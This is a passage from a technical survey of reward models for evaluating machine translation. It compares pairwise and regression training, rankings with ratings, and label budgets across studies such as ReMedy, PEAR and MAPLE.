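Adding a constant to every score or multiplying all the scores by a positive number leaves their order unchanged, so a higher level or a wider scale does not explain the lower accuracy. The regularised model must order some translations differently. One possible reason is that wrong labels affect training more when the scores are far apart. If the model correctly scores one translation 10 points above another but the label is wrong, the loss is about 10, whereas a correct label would give a loss close to zero. Regularisation would limit this effect by keeping the differences small. A developer could test this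 by penalising only the average score of each pair, which would constrain the level of the scores but not their scale. If accuracy stayed near 66%, large score differences would be the likelier cause.

Every pair compares two translations of the same source, so adding 2 to the scores of all translations of one sentence doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss. This matters when a developer selects training data by comparing scores across sources, but not when they rank candidate translations of one sentence or use GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score. ReMedy's penalty keeps scores for different sources in a similar range, but it doesn't ensure that a score of 2 means the same quality for every sentence.

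### How large the margin should be

Tan and Monz define the margin as the difference between raw human ratings. For Direct Assessment, the margin is at least 25 points because they discard pairs with smaller differences. But scores between −3 and 3 can differ by at most 6. The table shows the result when the preferred translation scores 1.2 and the other scores 0.4.

| Margin | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|
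| 0 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 4.21 | 0.99 |
| 25 | 24.20 | 1.00 |
| 75 | 74.20 | 1.00 |

The slope can't exceed 1, so margins of 25 and 75 have the same effect on training, even though the larger margin is meant to show a greater difference in quality. Even if the scores were 3 and −3, a margin of 25 would give a slope of 1.00, and training would keep moving the scores apart at full strength until the penalty stopped it.

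This is hard to reconcile with the ablation, in which adding the margin raised the standard deviation only from 0.50 to 0.63. The training code may rescale the ratings, but the paper doesn't mention this. Anyone who reimplements ReMedy should check the scale before combining DA and MQM data, since the smallest DA margin is 250 times the smallest MQM margin. A simple fix is to divide each difference by the length of its scale. A DA difference of 25 points out of 100 then gives a margin of 0.25, and an MQM difference of 5 points out of 25 gives 0.2.

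Zhu and colleagues use the size of the preference differently, multiplying the score difference by the difference in human ratings. On their scale from 1 to 6, a rating difference of 3 turns a score difference of 0.8 into a probability of 0.92, while a rating difference of 0.2 gives 0.54. When the two scores in each pair start out equal, the pair with the larger rating difference has 15 times as much effect on training. But its effect fades sooner as the score difference grows, so unlike a margin, this loss doesn't require a larger final score difference for a stronger preference.

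### Other ways to learn from pairs

Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, trained one version of their metric on rankings made from DA scores. XLM-R turns the source, the reference, the better translation and the worse translation into four separate vectors. Training moves the better translation closer to the source and the reference than the worse one, by at least a fixed margin. For the source, this triplet loss is:

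loss = max(0, distance to better − distance to worse + margin)

COMET's loss has one term for the source and a matching term for the reference. If the better translation is at a distance of 2.0 and the worse one at 2.4, a margin of 1 gives a term of 0.6. The term reaches zero once the worse translation is at least 1 further away than the better one. Widening the gap beyond that doesn't lower the loss, whereas it would with the Bradley–Terry loss. To score a single translation, COMET takes the harmonic mean of its distances to the source and reference, adds 1, and divides 1 by the result. Distances of 2 and 3 give a score of 0.29.

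Other models compare the two translations directly. *MT-Ranker* (Moosa, Zhang and Yin, 2024) takes the source and both translations as a single input and predicts which translation is better. It can compare their wording, but it can't score one translation on its own. Comparing every pair among 100 candidates takes 4,950 runs, while a reward model can score them all in 100. The pairwise results can also contain cycles, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. *Pairwise Neural Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019) describes the pairwise approach as arguably sufficient for most evaluation and development. That is reasonable for comparing two systems, but less so for filtering millions of training examples.

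MT-Ranker can be trained without human preference labels. It first learns to distinguish between sentences that follow from the source and sentences that do not, and then between human and machine translations. Finally, it trains on pairs labelled by an automatic metric, and on human translations paired with damaged copies, for example with 15% of the words missing. Removing this last stage hurt performance most. Adding human preference pairs improved results on every benchmark. However, in two tests, the largest version preferred a translation with a word left in the source language to a correct one more than 60% of the time.

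*Remedy-R* describes a model that writes out its reasoning about a translation's accuracy, fluency and completeness, then scores the translation from 0 to 100. It trains on pairs but can score a single translation afterwards. During training, the model gets no reward if its scores rank the pair in the wrong order. If the order is right, it gets more reward the closer its scores are to the human ratings. If only the order counted, scores of 100 and 99 would get full reward even if the human ratings were 100 and 0.

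The 32-billion-parameter version of Remedy-R, trained on about 60,000 pairs from two language pairs, averaged 73.4% on the WMT 2022 test, below the 75.1% of the 9-billion-parameter ReMedy. When the output was an untranslated copy of the source, xCOMET gave it an average score of 82 out of 100, while the largest Remedy-R gave it less than 3. However, the 7-billion-parameter Remedy-R gave such copies 77 with a reference and 90 without one, so written reasoning alone does not stop a model from scoring untranslated text highly. Writing an analysis of every translation also makes a reward model slower, which matters when reinforcement learning needs millions of scores.

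Zhu and colleagues did without a separate reward model by using the translation system's own log-probability as the reward, so training on rankings directly made the system more likely to produce the preferred translations. They built a dataset for this called MAPLE, in which professional translators rated five translations of each source. Training on rankings alone can make a good translation less likely just because another is slightly better, so their loss takes the size of the rating difference into account. They also trained the system to reproduce the best translation in each set, as regularisation.

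Log-probabilities have a further problem, because they depend on length. If a system gives every token (a word or part of a word) a probability of 0.5, a translation of 20 tokens has a log-probability of −13.9 and one of 25 tokens has −17.3. The longer translation scores 3.5 points lower before quality even comes into it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reduces this problem by comparing the system with a frozen copy of itself from before training:

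reward = β × ln(probability under the trained system ÷ probability under the frozen copy)

Here β is a constant. At the start of training the two probabilities are equal, so every translation has a reward of zero, whatever its length.

The DPO reward is a sum over tokens, so it can also show which words raised or lowered the score. Feng, Ren and colleagues (2025) used this in *MT-RewardTree* to guide a system as it translated. To create training pairs, they took the system's two most likely next tokens, completed the sentence three times from each, and scored the results with COMETKiwi. The token with the higher average score became the preferred one, so the labels reflect COMETKiwi's scores rather than human judgements.

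Their best model chose the right next token in 66.0% of test cases and the right complete translation in 86.3% of pairs that began with the same words, as its training pairs did. For pairs without a shared beginning, its accuracy fell to 62.8%, compared with 77.8% for the mid-sized MT-Ranker. Finished translations that need ranking usually come in pairs of this second kind, so good results at the token level don't guarantee a good reward model for complete translations.

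### Testing on held-out pairs

Developers usually test a reward model on preference pairs kept out of training. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred translation gets the higher score, and guessing gives 50%. Many translation studies instead report a version of Kendall's tau:

tau = (correct pairs − incorrect pairs) ÷ all pairs

Without ties, tau equals twice the accuracy minus 1. On the WMT 2020 data, the largest MT-Ranker had an average tau of 0.522 for translation out of English, which means it ranked about 76% of pairs correctly. For translation into English, its tau was 0.220, or 61%. The test included only pairs whose DA scores differed by at least 25 points. ReMedy's segment accuracies of 52–59% aren't comparable with these figures, because that test also includes ties.

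*M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) is a multilingual test of reward models that includes translation between English and both German and Chinese. Its translation pairs come from MAPLE, which has five translations of each source, rated from 1 to 6. An easy pair contains the highest-rated and lowest-rated translations, and a hard pair contains two of the other three, with similar ratings that differ by at least 0.5. There are 100 easy and 100 hard pairs for each of the four translation directions.

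GPT-4o had the highest average accuracy of the models tested in 2024, at 82.5%, but it scored 92.8% on the easy pairs and only 72.3% on the hard ones. Eurus RM 7B, a much smaller general-purpose reward model with a scoring layer, averaged 80.0%. With 100 pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so a small lead in one translation direction could be due to chance. Even the overall averages, based on 800 pairs, are uncertain by nearly 3 points.

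Accuracy also ignores the size of the score differences. Doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged, but for pairs with a difference of 0.8, it lowers the loss from 0.37 to 0.18 if the pair is correctly ordered and raises it from 1.17 to 1.78 if not. The Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs can therefore reveal overconfidence that accuracy does not. A more direct check is to collect the pairs for which the model gives one translation about a 70% probability of being preferred, and see whether annotators preferred that translation about 70% of the time.

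Even a model that passes these tests may not be a good reward for training a translation system. Gureja and colleagues note that in English, more accurate reward models haven't always produced better language models, and they didn't test whether the same is true in other languages. Held-out pairs usually come from the same kinds of systems as the training pairs, but reinforcement learning changes the translation system, which can then produce translations unlike any the annotators judged.

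## Whether rankings or ratings teach a reward model more

A developer decides whether annotators rank or rate translations, and also whether the model learns to predict scores or to pick the better of two translations. *Ranking vs. Regression in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Duh, 2008) argued for ranking translations instead of scoring them. Ten years later, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler collected both kinds of judgement for the same translations, trained a reward model on each, and used both models to train a translation system. Ratings worked better than rankings. In two more recent studies, pairwise training worked better than score prediction, but the annotators had given ratings.

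### Two kinds of judgement for the same translations

After an earlier system failed to learn from e-commerce star ratings, Kreutzer and colleagues wanted to know how to collect feedback that a system could learn from. They translated German sentences from TED talks into English with two systems, one trained on general text and one adapted to TED talks. They then picked 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but differed greatly in how closely they matched the reference.

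Fourteen students chose the better of the two translations in each pair or stated no preference. Sixteen students rated the same 800 translations one at a time, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). All spoke fluent or native German and English, and none saw a reference translation. A quarter of the material appeared twice to measure each annotator's consistency.

| Krippendorff's alpha | Ratings | Rankings |
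|---|---|---|
| All annotators | 0.231 | 0.239 |
| All annotators, z-scores | 0.282 | – |
| Most self-consistent annotators only | 0.506 (8 of 16) | 0.391 (5 of 14) |
| Without the most disputed items | 0.324 | 0.352 |
| Annotators with themselves, average | 0.401 | 0.509 |

Before any correction, the two formats were almost equally reliable. Converting each person's ratings to z-scores made them more reliable because some students were stricter than others, but rankings have no equivalent correction. Annotators agreed with themselves more often when ranking, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant.

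After filtering, the more reliable format depended on what the researchers had removed. Ratings were more reliable when the researchers dropped inconsistent annotators, and rankings were slightly more reliable when they dropped disputed items and kept at least 70% of the material. To be kept, annotators needed a self-agreement of at least 0.49 for ratings and 0.66 for rankings.

The results don't justify rejecting the common belief that comparing two translations is easier than rating one, although Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence cite the filtered figures of 0.51 and 0.39 as evidence against it in their 2020 overview. The unfiltered figures are level, and the students found ranking slightly easier, giving it 5.7 on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy), against 4.8 for rating.

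Some pairs were much harder to rank than others. Everyone preferred "multicellular communities" to "multi-tent communities". But when one translation had "offered the people something" and the other "offered people anything", the published mean and standard deviation imply that the annotators split eight to six. Raters had other problems, such as weighing different types of error against each other or scoring a long sentence with few but serious errors.

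### What the two reward models learned

Kreutzer and colleagues trained one model on the ratings by regression, minimising the squared difference between its score and the average human rating. They trained the other on the rankings with the Bradley–Terry loss, using the share of annotators who preferred each translation as a soft label.

Both models used the same small neural network. Its word vectors came from earlier training on translated text, but the rest was trained from scratch, whereas later reward models build on a pretrained language model. To stop the network from memorising so few examples, the researchers added 90,000 machine translations of general text, scored with BLEU. These supplied four out of five training batches.

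They tested the models on 1,314 other translations by comparing the learned rewards with translation edit rate (TER). TER is the number of edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, divided by the reference's length. Fewer edits are better, so a good model's rewards should have a strong negative correlation with TER. For comparison, they also replaced the human labels with simulated ones based on BLEU.

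| Labels | Correlation, ratings | Correlation, rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Human | −0.219 | −0.131 |
| Human, filtered annotators | −0.234 | −0.126 |
| Simulated with BLEU | −0.257 | −0.131 |

The ratings model did clearly better, though neither correlation is strong. With 1,314 translations, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.05. The choice of test sentences alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 0.088 gap between the two models, but it could explain the small changes after filtering.

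It may seem odd that filtering raised agreement so much and hardly changed the rewards. The likely reason is that the models learned from averages over many annotators, and filtering leaves fewer people to average over. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average, R, from the number of annotators, k, and the reliability of a single annotator, a:

R = k × a ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × a)

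Using alpha for a, the average of all 16 normalised ratings has a reliability of 0.86, and the average of the best eight has 0.89. For rankings, reducing the annotators from 14 to five lowers the reliability from 0.81 to 0.76. These rough estimates assume that annotators make independent errors and that all of them judged every item, as the published statistics suggest. But they fit the results, in which filtering slightly improved the ratings model and slightly worsened the rankings model.

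Because the labels are averages, the 800 translations also needed far more than 800 judgements. Including repeated items, 16 people gave about 16,000 ratings and 14 people made about 7,000 comparisons. A project with one judgement per translation would have much noisier labels.

### From rewards to better translations

Kreutzer and colleagues then used each reward model to adapt the general translation system to TED talks. For each German sentence, the system produced five translations, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring translations more likely. They kept the five translations close to the system's usual output because the reward models might score very different translations unreliably.

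| Training | BLEU on TED talks |
|---|---|
| None (general system) | 27.0 |
| Human ratings used directly, without a reward model | 27.5 |
| Reward model trained on human rankings | 27.8 |
| Reward model trained on human ratings | 28.1 |
| Reward computed from reference translations | 32.5 |

The reward models improved the system more than using the 800 rated translations directly, because they could also score new translations. The reward model trained on ratings raised BLEU by 1.1 points, and the one trained on rankings raised it by 0.8. The systems ranked in the same order on two other automatic metrics, and the results varied little across three training runs. Filtering the raters left the average at 28.1.

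The lower-quality reward, whose correlation was 40% weaker, produced a translation system that scored only 0.3 BLEU points lower. Both gains are small compared with the gain from rewards computed from references, although those rewards need a human translation of every training sentence.

It is uncertain how much of the gain came from the human judgements. The study has no reward model trained on the auxiliary data alone, and the labels for that data came from BLEU. Simulated labels led to nearly the same final scores as human ones, 28.2 for ratings and 27.8 for rankings. This could mean that the human labels were about as good as BLEU, or that most of the gain came from the auxiliary data. The rankings model's correlation with TER hardly changed when human labels replaced simulated ones, which fits the second explanation better.

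### Reasons the rankings did worse

The gap between ratings and rankings was even larger with simulated labels, which contain no human error, so annotator mistakes don't explain it. The amount of data may explain part of it. The ratings model was trained on 800 labelled translations, while the rankings model was trained on 400 labelled pairs, which gave it half as many training targets.

The test also favoured ratings because it compared scores across different source sentences, and preference pairs only show which translation of the same sentence is better. Suppose two translations of an easy sentence deserve 90 and 70 points, and two translations of a hard sentence deserve 60 and 40. A pairwise model could score the first two 1 and 0 and the other two 3 and 2. Both pairs would be in the right order, but the model's rank correlation with quality over all four translations would be −0.6.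 Ratings prevent this because they show that the easy sentence has the better translations. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence also list a fixed point of comparison as an advantage of ratings.

The same weakness affected the reinforcement learning. The training algorithm subtracted from each reward a running average of earlier rewards, which came from other sentences. If the reward model scored every translation of one sentence too high, training made all of them more likely, including the bad ones. GRPO avoids this by comparing translations of the same source, so reward models trained on rankings might do relatively better with it. Kreutzer and colleagues don't report how often each reward model ordered new pairs correctly, which would have been a fairer test.

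The auxiliary data may have helped the rankings model less, too. Kreutzer and colleagues turned each pair of BLEU scores into a preference with the formula that Bradley–Terry uses for rewards. If BLEU runs from 0 to 1, scores of 0.4 and 0.3 become a preference of 52.5%, and even scores of 1 and 0 become only 73%. Most auxiliary pairs were therefore close to ties. The researchers suggest that these simulated preferences carried less information than votes from several people.

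Finally, every measure of success relied on reference translations, and no people were asked which of the two trained systems translated better. A reward model that learned to give high scores to good translations with unusual wording would have lost points in both the TER test and the final BLEU scores.

### Pairwise training on a pretrained model

Tan and Monz reached the opposite conclusion with ReMedy. They argue that human ratings are too inconsistent for regression, and that a model learns more reliably from which of two translations people rated higher. To test this, they built a version of ReMedy on XLM-R and compared it with COMET-22-DA, a regression metric that uses the same pretrained model.

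| Accuracy on WMT 2022 (%) | COMET-22-DA (regression) | ReMedy (pairwise) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems, MQM | 82.8 | 85.8 |
| Segments, MQM | 54.5 | 55.4 |
| Systems, DA | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| Segments, DA | 55.4 | 55.6 |

ReMedy's lead on MQM systems is 3.0 points according to the scores in the paper's tables, but 2.6 according to its text, including in the published version. A 3.0-point lead means ReMedy put eight more of the test's 274 pairs of systems in the right order. On the DA data, which covers 13 language pairs instead of three, the lead is 0.2 points.

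Segment accuracy matters more for a reward model, which has to choose between translations of the same sentence. Nearly all of ReMedy's 0.9-point lead in segment accuracy on MQM comes from English–Russian, where it scored 52.2% and COMET-22-DA scored 49.5%. The difference was 0.1 points for English–German and Chinese–English. Tan and Monz report that the leads on the MQM data passed a significance test, but an advantage that comes mostly from one language pair may not carry over to others.

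Tan and Monz compared ReMedy with an existing regression model, COMET, rather than training their own, so the two models also differ in ways other than the loss. COMET turns the source, translation and reference into separate vectors before combining them, while ReMedy reads them together and can compare individual words. The training labels may differ too. COMET-22-DA, as its name indicates, learned from DA scores, whereas Tan and Monz also describe making pairs from MQM data. If the 2022 version of ReMedy trained on such pairs, that could explain why it outperformed COMET on MQM but barely did so on DA.

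The rest of the paper also doesn't show that pairwise training is always better. With the plain Bradley–Terry loss, the 2-billion-parameter ReMedy averaged 65.9% on the MQM test, below the 68.7% of COMET-22-DA, a model about a quarter of its size. ReMedy beat COMET-22-DA only with the penalty on extreme scores. The largest ReMedy beat MetricX-XXL, a 13-billion-parameter regression metric, by 6.2 points at the system level but only 0.1 at the segment level.

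### A closer match between the two methods

Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post ran a better-controlled comparison in *PEAR* (2026). Their model, also called PEAR, reads a source and two translations together and predicts the difference between the translations' human ratings. A score of +3 means the first translation is better by three points. For comparison, they trained regression models that score one translation at a time, using the same ratings, pretrained models and training settings. None of the models used a reference translation.

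The test set was the WMT 2024 MQM data for English–German, English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese. The table gives the average of system-level and segment-level accuracy. Some models were also trained on extra MQM labels generated by GPT-4.1-mini.

| Model | One translation at a time | Two translations together |
|---|---|---|
| 560 million parameters | 68.6 | 69.4 |
| 3.5 billion parameters | 69.0 | 69.8 |
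| 560 million, extra labels | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| 3.5 billion, extra labels | 69.4 | 70.1 |

The pairwise model beat the regression model in all four comparisons, by 0.7 to 1.0 points. The small pairwise model matched or beat the large regression model, so changing the method helped at least as much as making the model six times larger.

Some of this gain depends on an extra term in the loss. If PEAR predicts +3 for translations A and B, it should predict −3 when their order is swapped, and the extra term penalises deviations from this. Without it, the small model's average fell from 69.4 to 68.9, only 0.3 points above regression. PEAR also uses the Huber loss, which limits the effect of very large errors. Replacing it with squared error lowered the average to 69.1.

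PEAR takes both translations as input, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on differences would help a reward model that scores one translation at a time. Comparing two translations side by side may make small differences easier to detect, for models as well as people. Proietti and colleagues could have separated the two effects by training a model to score each translation alone, fitting the difference between its scores to the difference in ratings.

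PEAR can still give each candidate something like an individual score if a developer compares every candidate with the same fixed translation. In the WMT 2024 test, its rank among the metrics stayed about the same whether the fixed translation was a human reference or a machine system's output, even a very poor system's. But its scores are not fully consistent. The predicted difference between systems A and C should equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. On average, the two differed by 19% of the size of a typical score.

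### How the findings fit together

Only Kreutzer and colleagues asked people to rank translations. For ReMedy and PEAR, annotators gave ratings, and the researchers made pairs from them afterwards. The ReMedy and PEAR results therefore support pairwise training but provide little evidence about whether annotators should rank or rate.

Pairs made from ratings also record how much higher one translation was rated than the other, which a simple choice between the two doesn't. Tan and Monz used this difference to discard doubtful pairs and to set the margin in their loss. The margin had little effect in their ablation, but discarding close pairs may have mattered more, since it removes many of the labels most likely to be wrong. If so, part of ReMedy's advantage over regression comes from cleaner data. Tan and Monz didn't test regression on the same selection of translations.

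*PEAR* offers some evidence that the size of the quality difference between two translations is useful in itself. On 108,488 pairs without ties, the small version of PEAR picked the better translation 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.8% for a version of MT-Ranker ten times its size, which learns only which translation is better. But the two models also had different training data, and MT-Ranker was slightly ahead on Japanese–Chinese.

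Ratings can also produce many more pairs. If annotators rate ten translations of one sentence, the ratings give 45 possible pairs. These pairs are not independent, but collecting them as direct comparisons would take 45 judgements. The WMT data suits this approach because it has many systems' translations of each source. The 2018 study had only two translations per source, so its 800 ratings could produce at most 400 pairs.

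Those 800 ratings, which Kreutzer and colleagues made public, could help explain why the model trained on rankings did worse. A researcher could turn them into 400 pairs and train the same network on them with the Bradley–Terry loss. If that model did as well as the one trained by regression, the problem would be the students' rankings. If it did as badly as the rankings model, the cause would more likely be the loss, the smaller number of training targets or the test.

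For a new project, ratings are the safer choice on this evidence, because a developer can train on them directly or convert them into pairs, whereas rankings can't be converted back into ratings. The main difficulty is that annotators differ in strictness, and z-scores correct for this reliably only if each person rates many translations, as in the 2018 study. Even then, Tan and Monz cite work on MetricX in which z-scores improved segment-level accuracy but could reduce system-level accuracy. If the developer plans to train on pairs, it is simpler to have one person rate all the translations of a given source. A consistently strict annotator then lowers both scores in a pair by about the same amount, which leaves the difference between them largely unchanged.

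## How many labels are needed

Researchers have trained translation reward models on as few as 800 rated translations and on 60,000 or more preference pairs, but neither figure is a general minimum. The number needed depends on what the pretrained model has already learned, how close the translations are in quality, how many languages and domains the reward model has to cover, and how the developer will use the scores.

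### What the number depends on

Tan and Monz trained three versions of ReMedy on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2020, each with a different starting model. Average accuracy on the MQM part of the WMT 2022 test was 70.6% with XLM-R (about 0.5 billion parameters), 73.2% with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 75.1% with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. A better starting model therefore raised accuracy by 4.5 points without extra labels. *Remedy-R* also reports that accuracy rose with model size, from 71.9% at 7 billion parameters to 72.4% at 14 billion and 73.4% at 32 billion.

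Model size is only part of the explanation. On the DA part of the test, which covers 13 language pairs, the 2-billion-parameter ReMedy averaged 70.0%, while the XLM-R version averaged 71.1%. This may be because XLM-R was trained on text in about a hundred languages and Gemma 2 mostly on English. In the 2024 test, the largest ReMedy did worse than rival metrics on English–Hindi and English–Icelandic, and Tan and Monz suspect that Gemma 2 was trained on too little Hindi and Icelandic. But the same ReMedy model beat COMET and MetricX on English–Livonian and Yakut–Russian, even though Livonian and Yakut have far less text, so the amount of pretraining text doesn't fully predict the result either.

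Translations that are close in quality are harder to rank. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) reports a test of an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 19,767 pairs of translations, taken from a pipeline that repeatedly revised translations and scored them on a five-point scale. The model ranked about 68% of pairs correctly when their scores were less than half a point apart, and 96.2% when they were at least three points apart. A developer who only wants to reject bad translations can therefore stop collecting labels much earlier than one who wants to pick the best of several good ones.

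The most useful training pairs differ moderately in quality. Suppose two translations differ in only one feature, and each unit of that feature adds one point to the true score. If the translations are x units apart and annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, they choose the better one with probability p = σ(x). Each label then provides x² × p × (1 − p) units of information about the feature's weight. The higher this figure, the fewer labels it takes to estimate the weight.

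| Difference, x | Annotators choose the better translation | Information per label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.04 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 |

One pair with a difference of 2.4 provides about as much information as eleven pairs with a difference of 0.4, where the label is nearly random. At a difference of 6, the label is so predictable that it adds little information. But real translations differ in many features at once, and a model trained only on clear cases may never learn the subtle ones.

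Covering more languages can multiply the number of labels needed. *Seed-X* (2025) describes a ByteDance model that translates between 28 languages, which gives 28 × 27 = 756 translation directions. ByteDance collected about 20,000 preference pairs. An even split would have given about 26 preference pairs per direction, so the company concentrated on high-resource language pairs instead.

Labels in one language can also help in another. *Remedy-R* used training pairs only from English–German and Chinese–English. On English–Russian, its 32-billion-parameter version had a segment accuracy of 55.7%, against 49.5% for COMET-22-DA. It was slightly behind COMET on English–German and clearly behind on Chinese–English. The pretrained model's knowledge of Russian must have made up for the missing Russian labels. Labels may not transfer as easily between domains if people want different things from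 a translation in each. For example, ratings of translated news articles are unlikely to teach a model how politely a shop should address its customers.

The number of labels needed also depends on how the scores are used. A reward model that only ranks a system's candidate translations mostly scores translations like those the annotators saw. In reinforcement learning, it also has to score new kinds of translation, and more labels of the old kind may not help with those.

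### The square-root rule

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out how fast the error falls in the simplest case. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and that training estimates only the weights. This is like training the scoring layer of a reward model while leaving the language model underneath unchanged. If annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

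error ≤ C × √((d + ln(1/δ)) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of comparisons, C is a constant, and the error is the typical (root-mean-square) mistake in the score difference between two labelled translations. Because n is under a square root, halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. Going from 500 to 1,000 comparisons lowers the bound by 29%, and so does going from 50,000 to 100,000, which takes a hundred times as many new labels.

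For ranked lists, n is the number of rankings, not pairs. Splitting a five-way ranking into ten pairs puts ten terms in the loss, but the bound still falls only as the number of rankings grows. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao also prove that, with enough data, the Plackett–Luce loss gives more precise weights than splitting the rankings into pairs, if people rank the way the Plackett–Luce model assumes.

The formula describes a trend but can't be used to decide how many comparisons to collect. Its constant depends on how large the scores can get. For scores between −3 and 3, the proof gives a factor of about 22, multiplied by another, unspecified constant. Even if that constant were 1, guaranteeing a typical error below 0.1 with a thousand features and δ = 5% would take about 49 million comparisons. Real reward models work with far fewer, because the bound has to hold even in the worst case.

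The formula also assumes fixed features, but Zhu, Jordan and Jiao note that developers usually keep training the language model along with the scoring layer. The formula has no term for what a model learned in pretraining, so setting d to the 500 million parameters of the smallest ReMedy model would make the number of labels needed look impractically large.

Even for linear models, the bound covers only differences that occur in the labelled pairs. If the two translations in every pair are equally polite, the labels don't constrain the weight on politeness, so that weight can be badly wrong while the bound still holds.

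Zhu, Jordan and Jiao construct an example with four possible outputs in which choosing the output with the highest learned reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. This happens because outputs that annotators rarely compared have unreliable scores, and the highest score tends to be one that is too high by chance. They propose subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from each score, so that a rarely compared output needs a much higher score before it is chosen. Keeping the translation system close to its starting point during reinforcement learning has a similar effect.

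The same analysis suggests spending a small budget on labelling the pairs whose differences the earlier labels cover least, rather than random pairs. In translation, that might mean labelling pairs that differ in tone or terminology once there are plenty of labels for pairs that differ in omissions.

### MAPLE: 44,000 scores from professional translators

Zhu and colleagues built the MAPLE dataset to improve VicunaMT, a translation system they had made by fine-tuning Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, on 30,000 sentences with human translations. From old WMT tests they took 1,100 source sentences for each of four directions, German and Chinese to and from English. Each of the 4,400 sentences had five translations. One was the WMT reference, and VicunaMT produced the other four, one with beam search (which looks for the most likely output) and three with random sampling.

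Two professional translators scored every translation from 1 to 6 in steps of 0.2. They saw all five translations of a source at once, in random order and without knowing where each came from. A score of 3 meant that the main meaning was lost, 4 that the meaning was generally there but the language was mechanical, and 6 that a professional could have written it. The 4,400 sources, with five translations each and two scores per translation, produced 44,000 scores. Each translation's label was the average of its two scores. Another 800 sources served as a development set.

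Zhu and colleagues gave priority to source sentences on which VicunaMT's main output had a middling COMET score, from 75 to 85, and its four outputs varied widely in quality. VicunaMT already translated many WMT sentences well, so a random sample would have produced many sets of five good translations. The results may therefore overstate what 4,400 randomly chosen sentences would achieve.

The table compares several ways of training VicunaMT further on the same sources.

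| Further training | COMET, WMT 2022 | COMET, FLORES-200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.25 | 85.00 |
| On the reference translations | 82.07 | 85.62 |
| On the highest-rated translations | 82.06 | 85.78 |
| On all five translations and their scores | 83.00 | 86.30 |

Preference training raised COMET by 1.75 points on WMT 2022. Training on the references alone accounted for 0.82 points, so the human scores added about 0.9. Training on the highest-rated translation instead of the reference made almost no difference, even though the translators preferred VicunaMT's main output to the reference for 21% of sources. So the benefit came mainly from contrasting good translations with worse ones, and much less from finding better examples to copy.

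All four directions had the same number of labels, but the gains ranged from 0.7 points for German–English to 3.0 for English–Chinese. Vicuna's parent model, LLaMA, was weak in Chinese and had more room to improve. People also rated the new system's translations 2.5% to 5.0% higher than those of the system trained on references, on the same scale of 1 to 6, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. These human ratings matter because COMET had helped choose the training sentences.

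Zhu and colleagues then tested whether ordinary translated text could replace the scores. They trained VicunaMT on growing portions of 1.4 million human-translated sentences, mostly news commentary. More data didn't always help, and no amount matched preference training on MAPLE. They found the same with a second system, based on Mistral-Instruct. Better parallel text might have done more. *Seed-X* describes open bilingual datasets as often poorly aligned and unnatural, and reports good results from training on parallel text after several rounds of filtering and rewriting.

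The scores were also useful for training other systems. The MAPLE translations came from VicunaMT, but training on them raised COMET from 81.03 to 82.56 for the Mistral system and from 77.57 to 78.42 for one based on BLOOMZ. Both gains were larger than those from training on the references. A project can therefore spread the cost of its labels over more than one system.

### Which translations to keep, and whether order is enough

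Zhu and colleagues repeated the training with two, three or four translations per source instead of five. They either kept the highest-ranked translations or kept the best one and filled the remaining places from the bottom of the ranking. Including the worst translations always worked better, and the advantage was largest with two translations. Using all five gave the best results.

Two scores per source would not necessarily have been enough, because the annotators had to score all five translations to find the best and worst. A new project that scored only two would have to guess which two are likely to differ, for example by pairing a system's main output with a random sample. The experiment also doesn't show whether the same money would be better spent on more sources. The budget for 4,400 sources with five translations each would cover 11,000 sources with two each. That would add more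 vocabulary and topics but give only one pair per source instead of ten.

A separate ablation shows how much the size of the score differences contributed.

| Training of VicunaMT on MAPLE | COMET, WMT 2022 |
|---|---|
| Order and score differences, plus copying the best translation | 83.00 |
| Order and score differences only | 83.00 |
| Order, plus copying the best translation | 82.22 |
| Order only | 74.65 |

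Without the score differences, the result was only 0.15 points better than training on the references. On this evidence, five-way rankings from the same translators would have helped much less than their ratings did. According to earlier theoretical work that Zhu and colleagues cite, order alone is enough with unlimited data, but score differences make learning more efficient. If so, ratings would have the largest advantage over rankings when there are few labels.

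However, MAPLE trains the translation system directly, with the system's log-probability as the reward, so suppressing good second-best translations damages the system itself. This would explain the sharp drop to 74.65. A separate reward model can give the second-best translation a low score without this harm, because it doesn't produce translations. The 44,000 scores are therefore better evidence of how many labels can improve a translation system than of how many a separate reward model needs, or of how well such a model would work without score differences.

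### Seed-X and PMMT

Seed-X has a separate reward model, trained on 20,000 human preference pairs. Its developers built it by adding a scoring function to the Seed-X base model, which had already learned from trillions of words in 28 languages. The preference data covers only high-resource language pairs because, according to the paper, annotation is expensive and qualified annotators are hard to find. The paper elsewhere lists English, Chinese, Russian, French, Spanish and German as high-resource, so the labels probably come from some of these languages.

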